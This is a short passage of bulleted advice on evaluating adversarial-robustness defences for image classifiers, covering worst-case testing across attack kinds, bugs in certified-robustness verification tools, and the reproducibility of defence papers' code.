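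- **Other kinds of change.** Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. Testers should therefore try several kinds of attack and report the worst result.
- **The certificates.** Software that computes guarantees can have bugs too, and Talluri describes a test that exposed some in three established verification tools. Attacking images inside their certified radius is a cheap way to look for them.
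- **The code.** Other people need the code, the trained weights and the exact software versions to attack a defence for themselves. Most of the 211 defence papers that Carlini and colleagues selected failed this check, because the code would not run after a few hours of work.
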